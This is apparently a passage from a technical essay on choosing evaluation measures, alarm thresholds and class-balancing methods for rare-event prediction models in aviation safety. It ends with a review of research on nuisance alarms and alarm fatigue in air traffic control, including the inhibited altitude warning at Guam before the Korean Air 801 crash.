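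They add that if the base rate in a test set is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore the coefficient. That rules it out for most tests of accident prediction, because the developer decides how many safe flights to include. The coefficient is still useful for sorting an existing archive, such as the NTSB's, where the test set has the same mix of classes as the records being sorted.

A precision-recall curve shows how precision falls when events are rarer, but a ROC curve doesn't. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated models on 1,000 events with either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. The ROC curves were the same in both cases. One point on them represented 500 hits and 160 false alarms with 1,000 non-events, but 500 hits and 1,600 false alarms with 10,000. Precision at that point fell from about 75 to 25 percent.

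A more serious problem for predicting accidents is that models with the same ROC area can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. In the paper's simulation, two of the models had an ROC area of 0.8, but one ranked many events at the very top while the other mixed them with high-scoring non-events. The paper's score distributions imply that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the first model would catch 32 percent of events and the second only 4 percent. An airline could hardly tolerate a higher false-alarm rate, so most of the ROC curve, and most of the area under it, describes thresholds the airline would never use.

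The two areas can also rank programs differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for genes of a particular kind on a set of 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. RNAmicro had the best ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision-recall area, 0.106. Both programs did better than guessing, which would have had a precision-recall area of 0.008.

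McDermott, Zhang and colleagues reject the common claim that the precision-recall area is better simply because events are rare (*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, 2024). They prove that the ROC area weights all ranking errors equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 flights by risk, and the two that had accidents are in 2nd and 500th place. Moving either of them up one place, past a safe flight, raises the ROC area by 0.0005. The precision-recall area rises by 0.25 if the flight in 2nd place moves to 1st, but by only 0.000004 if the one in 500th moves to 499th.

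McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice depends on where improvement matters, whatever the base rate. They recommend the ROC area when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, or when misses are much worse than false alarms and the threshold will therefore be low. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms cause serious problems and users will follow up only the top of the list. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they dispute, 167 of them without citing a source.

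They also show that tuning a model to the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. The effect was clear in simulations where one group's base rate was five times the other's, but results were mixed in real data with smaller gaps. Turboprops have about four times the accident rate of jets, so a developer who tunes a model to this area might improve its ranking of turboprop flights and neglect jets, which had most of the accidents in 2025. Recall would be worth checking separately for each group.

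Van Calster and colleagues go further in defending the ROC area and see no grounds for calling it misleading when events are rare. They judged 32 measures by two standards. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. Second, it should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the harm from each kind of error. In the published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures meet both standards, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, informedness and the Matthews coefficient fail the first standard at most of the thresholds a user would have reason to choose.

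An improper measure can lead a developer to keep wrong probabilities, as an example from cancer medicine shows. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated. In a test on 894 women, 23 percent more tumours were malignant than the model's probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, more women were above the threshold, so recall improved. But false alarms also increased, which made accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient worse.

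They recommend reporting the ROC area, a plot of calibration (whether events occur as often as the model's probabilities imply), the spread of scores in each class, and a measure that counts the harm from each error. Their advice to include harm applies well to aviation, but their confidence in the ROC area applies less well, because nearly half of the women in their example had cancer, whereas aviation accidents are rare. They also say that no value of the ROC area is enough to call a model useful.

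### Matching the measure to the question

People who disagree about summary measures are often answering different questions. A researcher comparing two methods before anyone has decided how to use them can reasonably choose the ROC area. A safety department usually knows more about how it will use a model. If its analysts have time for a fixed number of reviews, it can compare the models' recall when each flags exactly that many flights. Every model then raises the same number of alarms, so the department doesn't have to decide how many false alarms it would accept for one more hit. This measure also ignores improvements in how a model ranks flights that nobody will review.

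Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate in advance, because the right level depends on the base rate and the consequences. Their objection is fair for a round number such as "at least 90 percent recall", but weaker against a limit based on the number of analysts.

| Question | Suitable measure | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model do better than guessing at this threshold? | Informedness or balanced accuracy | No |
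| Which of two models, tested on sets with different shares of events, separates the classes better? | Informedness, with recall and the false-alarm rate beside it | No |
| Which model ranks cases better, if nobody has chosen a threshold? | ROC area | No |
| Which model finds more events in a fixed number of reviews? | Recall with that share of cases flagged | Very little when events are rare |
| Which model has the best top of the list, if the number of reviews is undecided? | Precision-recall area, on the same test set for every model | Yes |
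| How well does a model sort an archive whose mix of classes will stay the same? | Matthews coefficient, or F1 if one class matters more | Yes |
| How often will an alarm be right? | Precision, converted to the base rate in service | Yes |
| Can a user take the stated probabilities at face value? | Calibration plot | Yes, if the model isn't adjusted |
| Is it worth acting on the alarms? | A measure that includes the cost of each error | Yes |

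Developers should choose the measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever measure favors their preferred model. Chicco and colleagues ranked four models on tissue samples from 62 people, and the model that came first by informedness came last by the Matthews coefficient.

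## Setting the alarm threshold

A confusion matrix describes a model at one threshold, and changing the threshold changes the matrix. The table shows this for the imaginary accident model, using IATA's 38.7 million flights and 51 accidents. The scores follow the same distributions as in the previous section. Each threshold is a probability of an accident.

| Raise an alarm above | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
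|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 49 | 1,063,000 | 95% | 0.005% |
| 9 in a million | 46 | 387,000 | 90% | 0.012% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 29 | 10,800 | 56% | 0.26% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3% | 71% |

The model ranks flights equally well in every row, with an ROC area of 0.995. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) reports that every mainstream software library defaults to a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who doesn't choose a threshold gets the results in the last row.

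With a threshold of 0.5, a model raises an alarm only if it calculates that an accident is more likely than not. If its probabilities are right, such a flight is about 380,000 times as risky as average. Even this implausibly good model would flag only about two such flights a year worldwide. A model with an ROC area of 0.9, which is still very good, would flag none. Its confusion matrix would be the same as the majority rule's, so a developer might discard a useful model.

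The same thing happens with much more common events. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 1 percent of cases were events and the predictors were informative enough for an ROC area of about 0.75. Median recall at the 0.5 threshold was zero.

### The cost of acting and the loss it averts

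Suppose that acting on an alarm costs *C*, an accident costs *L*, and the action prevents a fraction *e* of the accidents that would otherwise happen. For a flight with accident probability *p*, acting averts an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It is worth doing when that exceeds *C*, so the rule is to

act when *p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

The following figures are illustrative. An accident costs $200 million and the action prevents half of them, so *e* × *L* is $100 million.

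| Action | Cost | Worth taking above | Compared with average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the flight before departure | $200 | 2 in a million | 1.5 times |
| Cancel the flight | $50,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 380 times |

How much precision is acceptable therefore depends on what an alarm triggers. At the review threshold, only 0.005 percent of alarms are correct, yet the reviews would cost $213 million a year and avert about $4.9 billion in losses. Cancelling every flight with a predicted risk above 9 in a million would cost $19.4 billion and avert $4.6 billion, although the precision is more than twice as high. Raising the cancellation threshold to 5 in 10,000 would reduce the cost to about $540 million and avert $2.9 billion.

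These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. A loss of $200 million might be right for a crash that destroys an airliner, but only 8 of the 51 accidents IATA counted were fatal. If the average accident cost $20 million, both thresholds would be ten times higher. The fraction *e* of accidents that a review prevents is usually harder to estimate than the loss. If a review prevented one accident in 100 instead of one in two, it would be worth its cost only when the risk of an accident was above 1 in 10,000, or 76 times the average. An airline that doesn't know how well its reviews work can't tell how many alarms it should want. The cost of acting should also include any effect of false alarms on the staff who receive them.

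### Net benefit

Net benefit applies the same rule to a whole test set. Acting on a hit gains *e* × *L* − *C*, and acting on a false alarm loses *C*. If *t* is the threshold from the cost rule, each false alarm cancels *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) of a hit:

net benefit = [hits − false alarms × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] ÷ all cases

At the cancellation threshold of 5 in 10,000, about 2,000 false alarms offset one hit. The table compares ways of deciding which flights to cancel. It doesn't divide by the total number of cases, so the last column is in hits per year.

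| Cancel | Hits | False alarms | Net hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every flight | 51 | 38,700,000 | −19,300 |
| Flights above 9 in a million | 46 | 387,000 | −148 |
| Flights above 5 in 10,000 | 29 | 10,800 | 23 |
| Flights above 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A model is useful for an action only if it beats both acting on every flight and acting on none, since neither policy needs a model. The third row fails that test, despite its recall of 90 percent.

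The formula uses the number of false alarms expected in service. If the test set includes only a sample of the safe flights, its false alarm count needs converting first.

### A fixed number of reviews

People may never agree on what an accident costs or how many of them a review prevents. A safety department can then let its workload set the threshold, by flagging only as many flights as its analysts can review. For an airline with 500,000 flights a year, the imaginary model gives:

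| Reviews a year | Share of flights | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 77% |
| 2,500 | 0.5% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 94% |

This method works even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as they produce a good ranking. In the table, adding enough analysts to go from 5,000 to 10,000 reviews raises recall by four points, which for an airline of average risk means catching one more accident in about 38 years. At the illustrative prices above, the extra reviews would still pay for themselves, costing $1 million a year and averting $2.6 million in losses.

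If analysts have to finish each review before departure, a limit of 5,000 reviews a year becomes about 14 a day. Flagging the 14 top-ranked flights every day keeps the workload steady, but the fifteenth-ranked flight on a stormy day may be riskier than the first on a calm one. The airline could instead use a fixed threshold, set so that last year's flights would have produced 5,000 alarms. This directs reviews to the flights with the highest predicted risk across the year, but makes some days much busier than others.

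Developers should set the threshold on data not used to train or test the model. If they pick the threshold that looks best on the test set, the reported result will overstate how well the model performs on new data.

### How resampling and class weights work

Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5 and change the training instead, so that more cases score above it. Random undersampling discards non-events until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling duplicates events, and SMOTE adds artificial ones. Class weights leave the data alone but increase the training penalty for errors on the rare class, usually in inverse proportion to its share of cases.

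Much of the effect of these methods resembles that of lowering the threshold. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an event, so the odds are 1 to 999. Undersampling balances the classes by keeping one non-event in 999, which multiplies the odds of an event by 999 in any group of similar cases. A model trained on the balanced data will give a probability of 0.5 to a case whose real probability is 1 in 1,000, so a threshold of 0.5 on that model is like a threshold of 0.001 on a model trained on the original data.

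The correction is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Balancing adds ln 999, or about 6.9, to the log-odds of every case, so subtracting 6.9 restores the real odds. A predicted probability of 90 percent, for example, becomes 0.9 percent. At the airline accident rate, the correction is 13.5, and a predicted probability of 99 percent becomes about 1 in 7,700.

Balancing the classes therefore means raising an alarm for every case of above-average risk, as maximising informedness does. It fixes how many false alarms count as much as one missed accident, even if nobody chose that number. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan proved a theorem for setting this trade-off deliberately, by choosing a mix of classes that reflects how serious each type of error is. But he also argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods.

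Incident recall in Sharma's random forest rose from 27 to 84 percent with SMOTE, but lowering the alarm threshold might have achieved most of that gain. Comparing recall after lowering the original forest's threshold until it flagged as many records as the forest trained with SMOTE would show how much SMOTE had added.

### The evidence on lost calibration

A model is calibrated if, when it gives flights a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, about one in 10,000 of them has one. The cost rule depends on calibration. If the airline balanced the imaginary model's training data, left its probabilities uncorrected, and cancelled every flight with a predicted risk above 5 in 10,000, it would cancel about six flights in ten.

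Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the effect of balancing using data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20 percent of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model. At a threshold of 0.5, a model trained on the original data had a recall of 31 percent and left 96 percent of benign tumours unflagged. Balancing the data brought both figures to around 75 percent. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.19, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, did the same.

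The balanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. At treatment thresholds of 30 percent or more, their net benefit was negative, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody.

In the simulations, the balanced models' overestimate closely matched the log-odds correction. When events made up 1 percent of cases, the correction is ln 99, or 4.6, and the median shift required to fix the models was at least 4.5. At 10 percent, the correction is 2.2 and the median shift was at least 2.1. Balancing never raised the median ROC area. Undersampling often lowered it, which is unsurprising when it reduces 2,500 cases with 25 events to about 50.

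These results were for logistic regression only, but later studies have tested other models:

- Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling lowered the ROC area slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method. It also worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080.
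- *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports a benchmark with 106 datasets and six kinds of model. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5 percent of comparisons by the G-mean, which combines recall with the share of non-events left unflagged and so depends on the threshold. By ROC area it won 49.7 percent, and by precision-recall area 34.3 percent. It made the Brier score worse in 470 of 636 comparisons.
- Liu measured the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in tree-based models. It rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.058 with class weights, but to 0.186 with undersampling.

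Liu's small figure for SMOTE may not apply to accident prediction, because events made up at least 23 percent of cases in four of the five datasets, and accidents are much rarer than that.

After undersampling, subtracting the log-odds correction should be enough to repair the probabilities if the remaining data are plentiful. Liu found that this correction doesn't work for SMOTE, because the artificial cases change where events lie in the data as well as how common they are. The alternative is to recalibrate the model by fitting a curve from its scores to the observed frequencies, using real cases held back from training. Recalibration cut the gap for SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the probabilities.

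Recalibrating a model of airline accidents also requires more accidents than a single airline has. A calibrated model's probabilities should add up to roughly the number of accidents. For an airline with 500,000 flights of average risk, the total for a year is 0.66. Probabilities ten times too high would imply six or seven accidents, so the error would probably be obvious within a year. Probabilities that were double what they should be could go unnoticed for many years.

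### When resampling is worth using

The best reason to undersample is that a developer with 38 million safe flights may not be able to train on all of them, and most add little information. For their Montreal model, Hébert's team kept one collision-free hour in 1,000. The log-odds correction for that sample is ln 1,000, which is again 6.9. Undersampling causes problems when developers have very few events and remove non-events until the two classes are equal in size. One of Liu's datasets had only 34 events, and undersampling left about 50 training cases. The calibration gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395, and a control experiment suggested that the tiny training set was the main cause.

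Resampling can also improve the ranking when the model is weak. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a 2019 benchmark by Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average ROC area from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree and from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine. Lowering the threshold can't do that, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The benchmark did not include strong ensembles such as random forests, and later studies mostly find no gain for them.

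There is a theoretical reason to expect some exceptions. Parra and co-authors proved that, with enough data, moving the threshold is the best approach if the type of model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, giving more weight to the rare class may help by making the model fit better near the threshold, even though it fits worse for cases that nobody would flag anyway.

Musayev's study gives the most favourable recent evidence for SMOTE. It covers 45 prediction tasks, 30 of them artificial, with up to 178 non-events per event. Musayev reports that SMOTE combined with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average, against 0.059 for tuning alone. Setting the results for each type of model side by side shows where the difference comes from:

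| Average change in F1 | Tuned threshold alone | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Only the neural network did better with SMOTE. For the other three, tuning the threshold alone was the better and simpler choice.

Musayev also expected poorly calibrated models to gain the most from tuning, but found almost no correlation between calibration and gain. This may be because F1 is highest at a threshold below 0.5 even when the probabilities are right. By the rule in the previous section, the best threshold for a calibrated model is half its F1, or about 0.3 if the F1 is 0.6.

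Tuning the threshold helped less when there were more than 100 non-events per event, probably because there were too few events to find the best value. For accidents, calculating the threshold from costs or workload makes more sense than tuning it.

### Artificial cases in the test data

Artificial cases belong only in the training data. A model tested on them may just be good at recognising whatever the generator produces. Testing on them is a common mistake. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined 110 published applications of resampling in full and found 46 that reported scores on resampled test data.

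Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025) probably made the same mistake in *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia*. They sorted 26,262 aviation occurrences into 3,402 accidents, 20,894 incidents and 1,966 serious incidents. Before they balanced the classes, all four of their models had a recall of zero for serious incidents and at most 9 percent for accidents. The neural network labelled practically everything an incident, so its 73.9 percent accuracy was just that of the majority rule.

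The researchers then created 16,000 synthetic accidents and 17,000 synthetic serious incidents using variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress real cases and can generate similar ones. Accuracy rose to between 95.0 and 99.9 percent. The random forest had a recall of 1.00 for every class.

Nanyonga and colleagues say that they used the artificial cases only for training and tested the models on real data. But they also say that they split the balanced dataset 4:1 into training and test sets, which would put artificial cases in both. Their preprint describes the same split, reports the same scores and doesn't mention keeping artificial cases out of the test set.

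The scores themselves can help settle the question, because accuracy is an average of the recalls weighted by class size. After balancing, logistic regression had recalls of 0.94 for accidents, 1.00 for incidents and 0.91 for serious incidents. If 73.9 percent of the test cases were incidents, as before balancing, accuracy would have to be at least 97 percent. The reported accuracy is 95.0 percent, which is what three classes of equal size would give:

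(0.94 + 1.00 + 0.91) ÷ 3 = 0.95

The support vector machine's reported accuracy of 98.7 percent is probably a misprint. Its recalls of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.90 would give about 95 percent with equal classes. The reported accuracy is close to what the real mix of classes would give, but the precisions rule that mix out. A test set with the real mix would hold about 5,252 records, so an accuracy of 98.7 percent would mean about 68 errors, but the reported precisions of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.95 imply at least 97. With equal classes, the precisions and recalls agree with each other and only the accuracy is wrong.

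The test data therefore very probably included artificial cases. If the researchers split the balanced dataset at random, about 82 percent of the accidents and 90 percent of the serious incidents in the test were artificial. In that case, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the models recognise real cases. Even if the test cases were all real, the researchers seem to have trained the generators on the whole dataset before splitting it, so information about the test cases could have leaked into the training data. In a sound test, the researchers would set aside real records first, then train both the generators and the models on the rest.

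The quickest way to check such a study is to add up the actual cases in each class of the test confusion matrix. A fifth of the real Australian accidents is about 680, so a test set with nearly 3,900 accidents must include artificial ones.

The same check exposes a problem in a model that rates the risk of private-jet flights before takeoff. In *AeroSafe*, Swetha, Subashini and colleagues had 49 records, four of them high-risk, and held back 20 percent for testing. They write that they applied SMOTE only to the training data. Yet their confusion matrix contains 580 cases, including 190 high-risk cases, of which at most four can be distinct real flights.

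## How false alarms affect the people who receive them

The cost rule in the previous section counts only the cost of the unnecessary action each false alarm causes, such as a $200 review. But false alarms can also change how people treat later alarms. People may respond late, check less carefully, ignore the alarm or switch the system off.

Even a slight drop in reviewers' care can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. For the airline with 500,000 flights a year, going from 5,000 to 10,000 reviews raises the imaginary model's recall from 90 to 94 percent. If reviews prevent half of the accidents the model flags, the share of all accidents prevented rises from 45 to 47 percent. But if the longer list makes reviewers a little less careful, and reviews prevent only 47 percent of flagged accidents, the overall share falls to 44 percent. The airline would then prevent slightly fewer accidents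 than it did with half as many reviews.

Researchers have studied this problem in hospitals, cars and air traffic control. Air traffic control is the closest of these to an airline's safety work, and two of its alarms have caused trouble for decades. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon get too close. A minimum safe altitude warning sounds when an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low to safely clear the ground or obstacles in its area.

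### False alerts and nuisance alerts

*Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms* distinguishes true false alarms from nuisance alarms. A true false alarm sounds although nothing has crossed the system's threshold, as when a tracking fault makes one aircraft look like two. A nuisance alarm sounds when the system is working as designed and something has crossed the threshold, but no response is needed.

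The confusion matrix has no box for nuisance alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the FAA, list several kinds, and they belong in different boxes:

| Why the alert is a nuisance | Example | Box in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| No action is needed | Two aircraft are heading for the same point, but one is about to turn | False alarm |
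| The controller is already dealing with it | The alert sounds while the controller is telling the pilot to climb | Hit |
| It is another controller's responsibility | The alert appears in a sector that the conflict doesn't affect | Hit |

An alarm system could therefore have perfect precision and still give its users no new information. Nuisance alerts also take more time than the check itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that people have to stop what they are doing to assess an alert, and then need time to refocus and resume.

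### The silenced warning at Guam

In 1990 the approach radar at Guam, a US island in the Pacific, received a minimum safe altitude warning system that covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. In March 1993 FAA technicians prepared new software that switched off the warning everywhere within 54 nautical miles. That left only a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the airport, with 3.6 percent of the original area.

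NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes this change as intentional, made to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to it until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The FAA could not give investigators the specific reasons for the change, though its later account, *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, also cites a high volume of nuisance alerts.

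The change took effect in February 1995, and the FAA missed several chances to reverse it. According to NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), an FAA evaluation in July 1995 noted the inhibition only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. New software in April 1996 contained the same one-mile ring. A second evaluation, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

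At about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit Nimitz Hill on Guam, about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio signal that normally guides a landing aircraft down at a steady angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. The captain went below the minimum altitude too early on two of those steps.

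A working system would have given the approach controller a visual and audible warning about 64 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB findings republished by the FAA (2022). The NTSB judged this long enough for the controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check him. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning and its failure to manage the warning system adequately were only contributing factors in the accident.

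The crew also had a working alarm in the cockpit. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) describes how the ground proximity system called out "minimums" 12 seconds before impact. If the crew had started to climb then, the aircraft would probably have cleared the terrain by about 450 feet. Nobody discussed the callout, and when the system warned of a high sink rate three seconds later, the first officer answered "sink rate okay". The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight and did not notice a visual-only warning on a separate radar display six seconds before the crash. An earlier, audible warning would have given everyone a much better chance, but someone would still have had to act on it.

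The FAA restored the Guam system 17 days after the accident, with its settings adjusted to reduce false alarms. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, along with at least one warning of real danger. Spending a minute on each alarm would have taken about 270 hours over two and a half years, which is very little compared with 228 lives, but controllers might not have taken the 16,000th alarm as seriously as the first.

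It also relies on hindsight, since we know about Guam's alarm only because an aircraft crashed there. When the FAA rechecked all 193 sites with the system, it also found one in North Carolina where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites then revealed a previously unknown inhibited area in South Carolina. When an alarm is silent, its users can't tell without testing it whether it is switched off or there is nothing to warn about.

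### How many alerts controllers could do without

In early 2006 two aircraft collided over the United States and another nearly hit an antenna. In both cases, the controllers seemed to have missed an alert or responded to it improperly. FAA managers asked for a study of how controllers respond to alerts, and Allendoerfer's team carried it out.

The researchers collected alert records from 22 facilities, most covering a week. Some facilities had very high volumes. The Los Angeles en-route centre, which handles aircraft between airports, had 5,269 conflict alerts in 14 of its busiest hours, or about one every ten seconds across all its sectors.

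There were more than 48,000 alerts, so the researchers concentrated on the sectors and hours that had the most. Analysts listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert, and noted anything the controller said to deal with the situation. The researchers counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did not respond and no operational error, such as a loss of the required separation, followed.

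| Type of alert | Alerts examined | No response | Nuisance share | Nuisance or redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 144 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alert, near airports | 376 | 167 | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 46 | 42 | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude warning, near airports | 132 | 80 | 61% | 87% |

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, give the same four nuisance shares. The last column, from the 2007 report, adds alerts that came after the controller had acted. When controllers responded to an aircraft, they did so before the alert about two thirds of the time. For en-route conflicts, adding two thirds of the remaining 38 percent to the 62 percent that were nuisance alerts gives a total of about 87 percent (62 + 0.67 × 38).

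These figures come from the sectors with the most alerts, so the average sector may have a lower share of nuisance alerts. The 91 percent is also based on only 46 alerts. Of the aircraft involved in en-route altitude warnings, 85 percent were in a special category, such as military or training flights that had arranged their manoeuvres in advance, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary airliners.

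A lack of response doesn't prove that an alert was useless. The controller may have looked at the screen because of the alert and correctly decided to do nothing, or may not have noticed the alert. The recordings don't show which happened.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend that the FAA make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because the large number of them may desensitise controllers. Their own data don't test this, since none of the 2,053 alerts in the sectors and hours they selected led to an operational error that desensitisation might explain. They infer the danger from research in other fields, such as a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of operating-room alarms.

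According to one finding, people do better without an automated aid if its reliability is below 70 percent. For rare accidents, a model that always predicts "no accident" would meet that threshold if reliability means accuracy, but no realistic model would meet it if reliability means precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

### Evidence for and against a "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task similar to flying while an alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. As the alert produced more false alarms, the students complied with it less and performed better on the flying task, presumably because they gave the alert less attention.

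Accident investigations seem to support this. In 2006 the NTSB cited 11 investigations in which controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted on it appropriately. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that desensitisation may have contributed. But investigators only examine cases that ended badly, so these investigations can't show how often controllers respond well to true alerts, or whether they would have responded better with fewer false ones.

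In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in live traffic. They used radar tracks from around 495 en-route conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true, and whether and how soon the aircraft changed course or altitude. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres.

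Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true alerts or responded more slowly. The extra unanswered alerts seem to have been false ones, which a good controller should ignore. The team's symposium paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts from five facilities, 47 percent of them false. It reaches the same conclusion and adds that facilities with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation.

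Wickens and colleagues conclude that the conflict alert needs no substantial changes, which seems to contradict the FAA team's advice. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things. The FAA team measured how many alerts controllers could have done without, while Wickens and colleagues measured whether false alerts harmed the response to true ones. Unnecessary alerts can waste a great deal of controllers' attention without causing anyone to miss a real conflict.

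Both teams also found that controllers often act before the alert. A controller watches the same aircraft on radar and is usually already looking for conflicts, so a distrusted alert is only a backup. The students had a second task and probably depended more on the alert. One of Wickens's results supports this explanation. When a conflict was hard to picture from the radar, controllers relied more on the system to detect it but complied less with its alerts. Those conflicts are a good place to look for a cry wolf effect in control rooms, if there is one.

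The reassuring result has limits too. The study compared only five facilities. A correlation across five points has to be at least 0.88 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The facilities also differ in traffic and staffing. Even at the best centre, 28 percent of alerts were false, so we can't tell from this comparison how controllers would behave if false alerts were rare.

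Rare lapses are even harder to detect. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. If false alarms caused controllers to miss one true alert in 1,000, a sample of 270 true alerts would have a 76 percent chance of containing no such miss.

The evidence that false alarms lead people to disable a system is more direct. Besides Guam, Allendoerfer and colleagues mention a 1990s accident investigation that found someone had muted an altitude warning's loudspeaker with paper and masking tape. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) reports that nuisance alerts have caused some air navigation providers to deactivate their safety systems completely.

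### Duplicate aircraft in West Africa

A system doesn't have to sound often for people to switch it off. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied all 315 short-term conflict alerts in a block of West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. That is about one a day. Three experienced controllers reviewed each case and judged 313 of them false, or 99.4 percent. (The paper gives the figure as 99.9 percent in one place and 99.99 percent in others.)

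Only 57 of the alerts involved two real aircraft. In 229 cases the system compared an aircraft with a duplicate of itself, because it had failed to match the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast. Another 29 involved no real aircraft, only two false positions close together. The paper attributes most of the remaining false alerts to controllers who closed a flight's electronic record just before it left their airspace.

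Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said they reduced their awareness of the traffic situation. Seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. These are self-reports, and the study did not measure the controllers' performance. With only two true alerts in 11 months, it could hardly have tested for a cry wolf effect. No incidents occurred, and Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts with the help of other, more accurate alarms.

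The case shows why it helps to sort false alarms by cause before changing the threshold. Correcting the duplicate positions would have removed 258 of the 313 false alarms without risking the two true alerts, which a higher threshold might have suppressed.

### What carries over to a safety office

The FAA's *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that use machine learning to generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend ways to resolve a conflict. It is for human factors specialists, programme managers and developers, and concerns air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. An airline safety office that reviews a list of flagged flights has some of the same problems, but not all.

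Prediction models can also produce nuisance alerts, which are correct but not useful. A model may correctly flag a flight because of a storm that the dispatcher has already planned around, or flag the same known problem at one airport every day. Both flags could count as hits in a confusion matrix. A safety office can measure the problem by having reviewers record whether they learned anything new from each flag and whether they acted on it.

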